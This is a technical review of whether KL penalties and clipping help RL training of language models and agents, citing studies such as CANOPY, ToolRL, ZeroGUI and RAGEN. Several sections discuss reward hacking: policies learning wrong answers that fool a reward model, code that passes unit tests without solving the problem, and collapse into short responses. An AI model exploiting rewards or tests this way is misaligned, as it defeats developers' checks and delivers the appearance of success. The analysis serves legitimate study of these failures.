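LOOP, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an early method for training on AppWorld without a critic. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as RLOO's advantage in PPO's clipped objective. LOOP is the same as RLOO when there is only one update per batch, as in that paper's experiments. The reward is the fraction of a task's unit tests that pass, so an unfinished attempt can still receive some reward.

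A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with LOOP completed 72.6% of AppWorld's standard test tasks and 47.2% of a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. This is good evidence that a group baseline can work over dozens of turns. It is weak evidence about whether clipping or a KL penalty is needed, because LOOP keeps clipping and the effect of a KL penalty can't be isolated from a score alone.

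In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) removed both the critic and the KL penalty but kept clipping. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to choose tools and fill in the tools' inputs. They removed the penalty so that the policy could adapt freely to their output format and reward. They report that this made training converge faster and gave comparable performance, but they give no figures for the comparison. The reported result fits the argument against the penalty, which predicts that removing it will speed up training but not necessarily improve the final score.

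*ToolRL* used dense rewards. A response earned up to 1 point for its format and between −3 and 3 points for its tool calls, with partial credit for the right tool name, parameter names and values. Qian and colleagues also split multi-step tasks into single steps and compared each step with a known correct call. The policy therefore never had to learn a long sequence of actions from a single reward at the end. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% on a leaderboard of tool-calling tests, up from 42.0% before training, but only 18.1% on the multi-turn part. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.8% on that part.

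The graded reward was important to the result. When Qian and colleagues gave credit only for a set of tool calls that matched the answer exactly, the overall score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 46.2% to 36.7%, and a Llama model's score dropped from 44.1% to 36.0%. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than two points. They sampled only four responses per prompt, so with an all-or-nothing reward many groups would have contained no successes, whereas partial credit can still separate better responses from worse ones in those groups.

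Yu and colleagues blame the safeguards more directly. Their baseline was GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2, a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 and equal weight for every token. A second recipe raised the upper clipping bound to 0.28 and penalized responses close to the length limit. On the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, the second recipe reached 70.9% on AIME 2024 and 68.1% on AIME 2025 within 450 steps. The baseline peaked at 54.7% and 40.9%, which the second recipe passed after about 100 steps.

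The better recipe also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, whereas the baseline lowered that share as it became more consistent. Yu and colleagues conclude that tight clipping and "strong KL-regularization" kept the baseline from exploring how to use its tools. But a KL penalty of 0.001 is far too weak to noticeably limit the discovery of a rare strategy. The two recipes also differ only in the clipping bound and the length penalty, so comparing them can't show that the KL term did any harm.

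The evidence about clipping is better, because some runs changed only the upper bound. Raising it from 0.28 to 0.315 let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reach the same score in 60 steps instead of 100. Raising it to 0.35 sped up the stronger 4-billion-parameter model's learning at first but led to worse results later. A bound that is too tight can slow an agent's learning, but these runs don't support removing the bound.

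### Two experiments in which removing the penalty hurt

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, trained agents to operate a computer from screenshots, by clicking and typing. They used GRPO, which has no critic, and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. They kept the KL penalty but replaced GRPO's usual estimator, k3, with k2 to avoid k3's very large gradients on tokens that have become rare. The change raised the success rate on a group of everyday desktop tasks from 26.1% to 27.2%.

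They then varied β, which was 0.1 in their main runs. The agent did worse on test tasks with no penalty (β = 0), a weak one (0.01) or a strong one (1). They suspect that the agent drifts and overfits to its current tasks when the penalty is too weak, and that it can't learn enough when the penalty is too strong. This supports both sides of the argument, since a large β held learning back but removing the penalty also hurt. The main runs gained 2.5 percentage points on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, so even the best setting had a modest effect.

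Pu and colleagues provide a more detailed test with CANOPY, a method that trains Qwen3-14B on AppWorld using GRPO's group advantage, no critic, and a reward of 1 only if all unit tests pass. It makes 32 attempts at each of the 90 training tasks, performs a single update on all 2,880 attempts, and repeats this 90 times. Clipping never takes effect because CANOPY never reuses an attempt. The method is in effect REINFORCE with a group baseline, and its only working safeguard is a very light KL penalty toward the original model (β = 0.0001).

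The trained model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 22.8% before training, so a fixed reference model didn't prevent a large change in behaviour. With a larger budget of turns and tokens at test time, the trained model reached 83.2%, and a single leaderboard run scored 86.9%.

For the first half of training, Pu and colleagues' agent learned almost identically with and without the KL penalty. After about step 70, the entropy of the run without the penalty collapsed, ending at 0.038 compared with 0.217 in the run with it. Its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the run with the penalty reached 87.3%. On the test tasks, removing the penalty lowered the score by 7.0 points, or about 12 of the 168 tasks.

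The first half of the comparison matters for the sparse-reward argument. If this penalty had delayed the discovery of new strategies, the run without it should have pulled ahead early, but it didn't. The theory predicts this result for so small a β, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strong penalty would have slowed this agent.

It's less clear how a penalty of 0.0001 helped so much. It may have mattered only once there was little else to learn from. By step 90, the anchored run succeeded on 99.7% of its training attempts. If all the tasks were equally easy, only about 9% of the groups would still contain a failure, and in the rest the KL term would supply the only gradient. The optimizer, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a tiny gradient can have a real effect when most of the others have disappeared.

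The few remaining failures could also destabilize the unanchored run. A single failure among 32 attempts has an advantage of −5.6, which pushes down the probability of every token in that attempt. The k3 penalty counters this more strongly the rarer a token becomes relative to the reference model, but the unanchored run has no penalty. The gradient norm ended at 47,000 in the unanchored run and 0.014 in the anchored run, which fits this explanation, though Pu and colleagues didn't test it directly.

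They trained only one model per variant. They estimate that rerunning the evaluation would change a score by about half a point, but that excludes variation between training runs, which they didn't have the resources to measure. The collapse in entropy and the huge gradients make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance alone, but the true drop in score could be well above or below seven points.

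### CANOPY's other ablations

The KL penalty wasn't CANOPY's most important component. The table shows what happened when Pu and colleagues changed one setting and trained again:

| Change | Final entropy | Test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 0.217 | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for passing some unit tests | 0.194 | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Average the loss within each attempt first | 0.140 | 74.1 | −5.4 |
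| Leave out the hardest tasks | 0.093 | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Remove the KL penalty | 0.038 | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 0.156 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Split each batch into two updates | 0.036 | 62.1 | −17.4 |

The last row counts against the claim that a KL penalty preserves exploration. That run kept the penalty at the same strength, yet its entropy fell as low as in the run without one, and its score was ten points lower than that run's. A penalty of 0.0001 can therefore help in one setup and fail to prevent collapse in a slightly different one.

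Splitting the batch meant that the second update used attempts from a policy that was already one update old. This mismatch may have caused the lost points, but the change also doubled the number of updates and halved the number of attempts behind each one, and Pu and colleagues say they can't separate these effects. The stronger versions of LOOP reuse attempts across several updates, which suggests that some mismatch doesn't always do serious harm.

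The result for group size is similarly hard to interpret, because the run with 8 attempts per task had the same number of steps and so made only a quarter as many attempts in total. Pu and colleagues say the most important missing check on their central claim is a comparison with equal numbers of attempts.

Entropy alone doesn't explain the scores either. The agent trained with 8 attempts per task kept more entropy than four of the other variants but had the second-lowest score.

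Results on the hardest tasks support the coverage argument more clearly. LOOP had dropped AppWorld's most difficult tier because it seemed to harm training. CANOPY used 32 attempts per task, and leaving that tier out lowered its score by six points. In the training logs, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing mixed results long after the easy ones had become uninformative.

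Partial credit helped a lot in *ToolRL* but lowered CANOPY's score by 1.8 points, a drop small enough that Pu and colleagues call it only suggestive. Group size may explain the difference, since 32 attempts usually include a success if the task isn't too hard, but four often don't.

Isolating infrastructure faults made a bigger difference to scores than anything in the table. In early runs, server crashes and corrupted environments counted as failures by the agent, and scores levelled off near 47%. After the change, comparable training recipes reached 73 or 74%. An algorithm that seems to fail on an agent benchmark may therefore be learning from wrong rewards, and differences between teams' AppWorld scores are poor evidence about their algorithms.

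### Collapse over many turns

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the KL penalty can make agents more stable. The paper compared PPO with GRPO by training small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: a choice between two uncertain payoffs (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and online shopping (WebShop).

Training often improved the agent at first, but then its performance collapsed. The exception was WebShop, where the model did well from the start. In Bandit, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might mean, but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. PPO's critic delayed the collapse in Bandit and Sokoban but not in Frozen Lake, where chance makes future rewards hard to predict.

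Warning signs appeared before the collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards within a group dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward held up until about step 90, so anyone watching only the average would notice the problem late. Sudden spikes in the gradient norm came later, and training usually did not recover after them.

Wang and colleagues stabilized their method by training only on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards, using a critic, removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping bound. Together these changes delayed or relieved the collapse and improved final success rates. They also report that removing the penalty and raising the bound each increased success rates and lengthened the stable part of training.

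With PPO on Frozen Lake, filtering out 25% of the prompts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and filtering out half prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less, probably because it already gives zero advantage to groups with identical rewards. PPO's critic gives these groups nonzero advantages when its predictions are wrong, so filtering removes more noise from PPO.

*RAGEN* also varied the number of attempts per prompt while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. With 4 attempts per prompt, a model trained on Sokoban solved 25.4% of Sokoban puzzles with a new vocabulary and 21.5% of Frozen Lake tasks. With 32 attempts per prompt, it solved 20.2% and 18.0%. A single attempt per prompt did worst on Frozen Lake, at 12.5%. This is some evidence against using very large groups of attempts per prompt when the total is limited, although each score comes from 256 test prompts and differences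 of three to five points could easily be noise.

Agents learned fastest when the trainer collected new attempts for every update, and more slowly when it reused each set for five or ten updates. After the first update, the reused attempts come from an older policy than the one being trained. Repeating a task doesn't cause this mismatch, as long as the current policy makes the new attempts.

### Whether repeated tasks explain the disagreement

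Pu and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with studies such as *DAPO* that dropped the KL penalty successfully. They think the penalty is unnecessary when there are plenty of new problems, because new data keeps the policy exploring. An agent that has to revisit a small set of tasks keeps reinforcing the same few solutions, and the penalty preserves some variety. If they're right, the penalty should help more when each task is repeated more often.

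The agent studies don't line up well with this prediction:

| Training run | Passes over the tasks | Attempts per task in each pass | Effect of removing the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY on AppWorld | 90 | 32 | 7.0 points worse |
| *ToolRL* | 15 | 4 | faster learning, comparable performance |
| CANOPY on software repair | about 3 | 16 | no comparison |
| *ZeroGUI* | 1 | 64 | worse |

CANOPY's AppWorld result fits, but *ZeroGUI* is a counterexample, since its agents needed a penalty even though they went through their generated tasks only once. *ToolRL* is a weaker counterexample in the other direction, because fifteen passes are far fewer than 90 and the partial credit may have protected the policy in ways that a sparse reward wouldn't.

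The software-repair run had 5,639 tasks instead of 90, but it doesn't show whether the KL penalty was needed, because Pu and colleagues didn't train a model without one. CANOPY raised the share of real software issues that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model could fix from 31.3% to 47.9%. Pu and colleagues used a penalty 100 times stronger in this run (β = 0.01), although by their own argument, fresher data should have made it less necessary.

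Wang and colleagues' Bandit task is even harder to reconcile with the proposal that repetitive training needs a KL penalty. They trained on a single pair of options, which is about as repetitive as training can be, and the run without the penalty was more stable. The filter, the critic and the wider clipping bound may account for most of that stability, so this is only weak evidence against the proposal.

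Some evidence suggests that new data protects exploration. Yu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of mathematics, science and programming problems kept entropy higher than training on mathematics alone, and the agent reached 50% on AIME 2025 in 150 steps instead of 220. But their GRPO baseline lost entropy early, even with a KL penalty. At 64 problems per step, 450 steps don't complete one pass over their 30,000 problems, so entropy can collapse before any problem is repeated.

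Repetition may matter mainly because it leads to mastery. CANOPY's unanchored run went wrong after the agent had learned to solve nearly all of its training tasks, and a large supply of fresh but easy tasks might have had the same effect. If so, a trainer might not need a KL penalty and could instead discard mastered tasks, add harder ones or stop earlier. If repetition itself causes the problem, discarding mastered tasks wouldn't be enough. Testing this would require training the same agent on a small and a large pool of equally difficult tasks, with and without the penalty, for the same number of attempts and updates.

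The reward is a more likely explanation than mastery for the result in *ZeroGUI*, because Yang and colleagues already discarded tasks on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. A second model judged success from the screenshots, and when they checked a sample by hand, only 61.5% of the attempts it had accepted were real successes. They found that accepting failed attempts did more damage than rejecting successful ones, and a policy trained without a KL penalty can move further toward whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

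## The case for an anchor when the reward is imperfect or other abilities matter

A reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike the responses it was trained on, and the KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to text that the reward model can score reliably. The penalty may also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. These are its main purposes, not faster learning, so an experiment in which the policy scores higher on the rewarded task without the penalty doesn't test either of them.

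### One puzzle, two rewards

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (2024) varied the reward on a fixed task. The model must combine three or four integers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on worked solutions, until it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of puzzles of unfamiliar types. They then trained it using PPO with its critic and clipping but no KL penalty. The true reward was 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for valid arithmetic that missed the target, and 0 otherwise.

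With the true reward, accuracy kept rising on both types of puzzle. With a reward model trained on the starting model's responses, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because the policy had learned to write wrong answers that scored well.

The reward model had looked reliable before this. When it picked the best of five responses to a familiar puzzle, the pick was right 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the true reward. On unfamiliar puzzles, its pick from five responses was right 10.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the true reward. With 20 responses, the gap widened to 12.7% against 26.9%. A reward model can choose well among ordinary responses and still fail when the search for high scores is more thorough.

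Zhang and colleagues report that a strong KL penalty stopped the model from learning and a weak one let performance drop. They give no values of β, so it's unclear how carefully they searched between the two. They replaced the penalty with a rule that gives a response a reward of −40 if any of its tokens falls outside the starting model's most probable choices, which together hold 95% of the probability. Within that set, the policy can change freely. With neither the penalty nor the rule, accuracy fell to zero. Their listed settings for training with the reward model include the rule, so the rule seems to have slowed the exploitation without ending it. It would also forbid any strategy that begins with an improbable token.

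### How exploitation grows with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in more detail. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a policy against the imitations using PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

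R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. According to the formula, a run that continues for 2.7 times as long as it should loses everything it gained.

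Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Such a law would help developers decide how many comparisons to buy.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy stopped drifting sooner, but at any given distance from the initial policy its true score was no higher than without it. They compare the effect to early stopping and warn that it may depend on their settings. A penalty can still help a developer who can't see the true score, because it can halt the policy before that score declines, but choosing β well requires the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

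Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the results of direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs.

### Which errors a penalty can contain

Whether a KL penalty can work depends on the kind of error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality V and an error X, and examines what happens to V as the policy is optimized for V + X.

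In the easy case, quality V and error X are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The penalized optimum reweights each response by exp(reward/β), which raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each and gives a KL divergence of 1/β². Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises both gains from 1 to 2 and quadruples the divergence. Half of any increase in average reward is an increase in quality, and weakening the penalty never lowers average quality.

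The hard case is a heavy-tailed reward error, where enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to responses with errors above 100 raises its average reward by about 1, and its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08. If it instead gives 0.01% to responses with errors above 10,000, the average reward again rises by about 1, but the divergence is only 0.002. The policy can therefore obtain a higher reward with almost no KL divergence and without writing better responses. If the error were normally distributed with variance 1, putting 1% of the probability above 100 would require a divergence of about 50.

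Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, but not that training finds them. They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in true score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but is erratic about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. A KL penalty limits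 how far the policy moves toward these responses, but it can't turn the policy toward better ones.

### Rewards that a program computes exactly

A reward of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so verifiable rewards avoid the worst case, but they can still reward the wrong thing. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2016 example in which an agent trained on the score of a racing game reached a high score without completing the course. The program counted the points correctly, but the points were a bad measure of racing. Similarly, code that just returns the expected outputs for the test inputs will pass its unit tests without solving the problem.

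Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compare two rewards that need no human judgement. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO's baseline, no critic, no KL penalty and only on-policy responses, which amounts to plain REINFORCE with a group baseline. When the reward was a correct final answer, accuracy on MATH-500 was 66.9% after 500 steps and 66.8% at the best earlier checkpoint, so there was no decline for an anchor to prevent.

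They then rewarded the model for writing responses that the original model considers probable. This reward is also exact, but a response's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so short responses tend to score higher. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, a 300-token solution scores −90 and a 10-token answer scores −3. Accuracy reached 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. When they fixed the length so that stopping early no longer increased the reward, the final accuracy was 60.0%.

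A KL penalty discourages an exploit of this kind in the same way as any other behavior that is rare under the reference model. For example, honest solutions to a problem might have a probability of 30% under the reference model and an exploit 0.1%. If the exploit earns a reward of 1.1 and honest solutions earn 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the exploit's probability relative to honest solutions by exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, honest solutions remain about 110 times as common as the exploit. With β = 0.01, the exploit becomes about 73 times as common as honest solutions. A penalty can therefore protect against exploits that are rare and only slightly more rewarding, if β is much larger than is common in reasoning work.

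The protection disappears on hard problems. If honest solutions start at 0.01%, the exploit starts out ten times as common, and the penalty keeps it that way even when both earn the same reward. Raising β doesn't help, because the penalty depends on how unusual a response is, and the honest solution to a hard problem is more unusual than the exploit. This is the strongest reason to doubt a KL penalty as a defense in sparse-reward training, where the developer wants the model to find and retain rare solutions.

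### Other ways to limit exploitation

Correcting the reward addresses the cause. Mittal and colleagues' fixed length is one example. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deducts 0.5 from responses of fewer than 20 words to keep its policy from collapsing into very short answers. Such rules need little compute and leave the policy free to move in every other direction, but someone has to anticipate or notice the exploit. They can also fail even when the exploit is known. The 2024 study of direct alignment corrected for length, which preference-trained models often exploit, and found that the correction didn't relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

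A developer can also cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this rules out the heavy-tailed failure but may misstate the goal. In their example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

Early stopping needs no change to the objective, and in Mittal's experiment it prevented a 44-point loss. It works only if the developer has a reliable measure that the policy isn't training on. The reward can't serve as that measure because it keeps rising when the policy exploits it. Early stopping also gives up any real progress the run might still have made, and even the best checkpoint in that experiment was three points below the run with a correct reward.

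### Forgetting

Training can also make a model worse at abilities the reward doesn't measure. Supervised fine-tuning on a new task often does this, and many researchers expected reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to do the same.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them much more for the same gain on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π) measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification problem and 71% in language models.

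Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy sampling. A policy that learns from its own responses can only reinforce what it already does, so it tends toward a solution close to its current behavior when a task has many. REINFORCE on correct responses alone caused as little forgetting as GRPO, whereas an offline method with negative examples caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

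They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a binary reward converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref). Training with a KL penalty leads to the same policy as β approaches zero, so a light penalty would be redundant. Ordinary gradient steps don't reliably reach this policy, because they tend to concentrate probability on the most likely correct answer. If two correct answers start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, a policy that gives only the first has a divergence of 1.20, compared with 0.92 for a policy that gives both and keeps their 3:1 ratio. In this example, training without a penalty stays close to the starting policy, but not as close as it could.

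*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the KL penalty on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. GRPO learned and forgot about as much with the penalty (β = 0.05) as without it (β = 0), except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Without a critic or any reuse of old responses, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on an arithmetic puzzle by 60.4 points without lowering its performance on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised the puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered performance on the other tasks by 36.4 points.

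However, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a small divergence does not guarantee little forgetting. In a simulation with simple distributions, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the target was far from anything the policy already did. Training on sparse rewards may involve that kind of distance.

Vision-language models forget much more. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows its average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and on all five at the end:

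| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

(GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses. CPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.)

At this size, the KL penalty reduced new learning by less than a point and preserved almost four points of earlier learning, which is a good trade. But Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tried. They explain that trainers compute the penalty on prompts from the current task, so a policy can match the reference model on those prompts and still change on all the others. To protect an earlier task, trainers would have to measure the penalty on that task's prompts.

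For that case, they prove that performance can fall by at most the square root of HD/2, where H is the maximum response length in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. This assumes that the reward on the old task varies by at most 1. The bound is loose for long responses. With H = 1,000, it reaches 1 when D is only 0.002, and beyond that it no longer limits the loss.

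Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, show how average scores can hide the damage. They trained models on a single task and looked for the benchmark, out of ten, that suffered most. After training on medical questions, the largest relative drops were:

| Model | GRPO, no KL penalty | GRPO with a KL penalty | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.4% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 56.6% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
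| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.4% | 52.7% | 3.6% |

The penalty roughly halved the worst loss in two models, but in the third, Gemma, the worst loss was much larger with the penalty than without it. Each figure comes from one run, so the Gemma result could partly be chance. Even so, the penalty is poor protection, because models trained with it still had losses of 25 to 53%.

CFA, their own method, also ties the policy to the starting model, but on different inputs. Before training, they feed the starting model 1,280 strings of random tokens and store a summary of its next-token predictions. During training, the policy is penalized when its predictions on those strings change. Only the summary is needed for this comparison, so the starting model doesn't have to stay in memory. CFA added about 11% to the time per step, compared with 37% for GRPO with a KL penalty. According to Kumar and colleagues' analysis,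 random strings aren't enough to protect abilities close to the trained task, which need real examples. The gain is also smaller for text-only models, which forgot far less to begin with.

The reassuring results may also not apply to off-policy training, which Shenfeld and colleagues say they didn't test. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy method for agents in which the same model also has to follow written instructions for evaluating and revising its actions. During training, the model lost the ability to follow those instructions, and the score eventually fell to zero in every run. The researchers stopped training before the score collapsed. They also considered KL penalties toward the original model, computed on the evaluation and revision prompts, which is where the penalties should go if Luo and colleagues' argument is right.

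Forgetting is therefore a good reason to use some kind of anchor when a model processes images, learns several tasks in turn or trains off-policy. It is a weaker reason to use the usual KL penalty, because that penalty measures drift on the prompts where the developer wants the model to change.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

A reward for correct answers also doesn't require readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly from such rewards, mixed languages within a chain of reasoning and was often hard to follow. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

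R1-Zero mixed languages despite a KL penalty, which is evidence that a light penalty doesn't keep reasoning legible. The coefficient was 0.001, so once mixing had become more probable, the penalty could offset at most a thousandth of a typical advantage. The penalty also compares the trained model with the reference model given the text so far. After a switch from English to Chinese, the reference model would predict more Chinese too, so the rest of the passage adds little to the penalty. Finally, each reset of the reference model carried any habitual mixing into the new reference.

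A stronger, fixed KL penalty would discourage language switching more, but it would also discourage every other departure from the starting model. The language-consistency reward targets only the switching. However, it works by counting words, so it does not penalize reasoning that is entirely in English but makes no sense.

Training without a penalty can do damage that doesn't show in the quality of a model's prose, unlike the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw. In the worst case that Kumar and colleagues found, a 67% drop, the Qwen model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty still wrote fluent, well-organized reasoning, but the reasoning no longer matched the picture. The model described objects that weren't there, jumped to answers and stopped checking its work.

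## Clipping and whether training is really on-policy

Clipping limits the damage from updating a policy on responses that a different version of it generated. It is unnecessary if the two versions are identical, but they can differ even in runs that developers call on-policy.

### One update per batch

For a single token, the gradient of PPO's clipped objective is

ρₜ Mₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where Mₜ is 0 if the policy ratio has passed its bound in the rewarded direction and 1 otherwise. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, use this form because it separates two things that PPO does at once. The factor ρₜ reweights the token to correct for the older policy that sampled it, and Mₜ decides whether to drop the token.

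Before the first update on a fresh batch, both factors are 1, which leaves the REINFORCE gradient whatever the value of ε.

Much of the evidence that clipping is unnecessary comes from runs that trained on fresh data. *DeepSeekMath*, *ZeroGUI*, CANOPY and the main Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe all made one update per batch, so their results show that a policy can learn without clipping on fresh data, but not whether it can on older data. Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, made only two updates per batch, so they didn't test older data either.

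A run that passes over its sampled responses only once can still be partly off-policy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produces 8,192 responses, which the trainer splits into 16 mini-batches, updating the policy after each. Fifteen of the 16 updates therefore use responses from an older policy. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that the training library verl splits batches in this way, while TRL does not. The same recipe can therefore trigger clipping in verl but never in TRL.

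### What goes wrong with older data

Practitioners also use older data to save time. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, and hardware sits idle if every update has to wait for the slowest. In asynchronous training, the sampling machines keep generating responses with old weights while the trainer updates the policy, so a response may come from a policy several versions old by the time the trainer uses it.

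In principle, importance weighting can correct exactly for training on responses from a different policy. It multiplies each response's gradient by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This weight is the product of all the token ratios, so it quickly becomes unusable as responses get longer. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the weight is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token, which is biased but much less noisy.

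Without any correction, wrong answers cause the most trouble. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 10% when the sampler wrote the batch, and training has since reduced it to 0.001%. In fresh samples the token would appear once in 100,000 attempts, so training would almost never push it down again. In the old batch it still appears 10% of the time, and each appearance pushes its logit down at nearly full strength, because the gradient of log π with respect to that logit is 1 − π. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective behind these updates has no maximum. The trainer can always increase it by making a wrong answer even less probable, which eventually ruins the model.

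Training on old data can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. The sampler chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. Averaged over the data, the push toward an action is its frequency times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second action but only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best one. If the data never changes, the policy converges on the second action. With fresh samples, the average reward would rise above 0.8 once the policy had nearly abandoned the worst action, giving the second action a negative advantage.

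The usual proof that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient also fails here. If μ is the policy that wrote the data, subtracting a baseline c adds

−c Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y) = c ∇KL(μ ‖ π)

to the gradient. This is zero when π and μ are the same. Otherwise a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler and a negative one pulls it closer. Choosing a baseline for stale data therefore also means choosing how strongly to anchor the policy.

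### Clipping holds rare tokens back most

Clipping prevents runaway updates by cutting tokens off, but the cutoff is relative. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage stops contributing gradient when it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper bound never affects it. (The token at 0.01 can still end up slightly above 0.012, because the last step may overshoot and updates to other tokens can carry it further.)

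*DAPO* uses this example to argue that clipping suppresses exploration. In its runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, since a looser lower bound would let training push rare tokens toward zero. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch, and the effect compounds over batches. If the token reaches its bound in every batch, it passes 50% after 22 batches with the old bound and after 16 with the new one.

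With ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. After the change, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%. The effect on entropy is more convincing, since a two-point gain from one in a series of additions could easily be noise.

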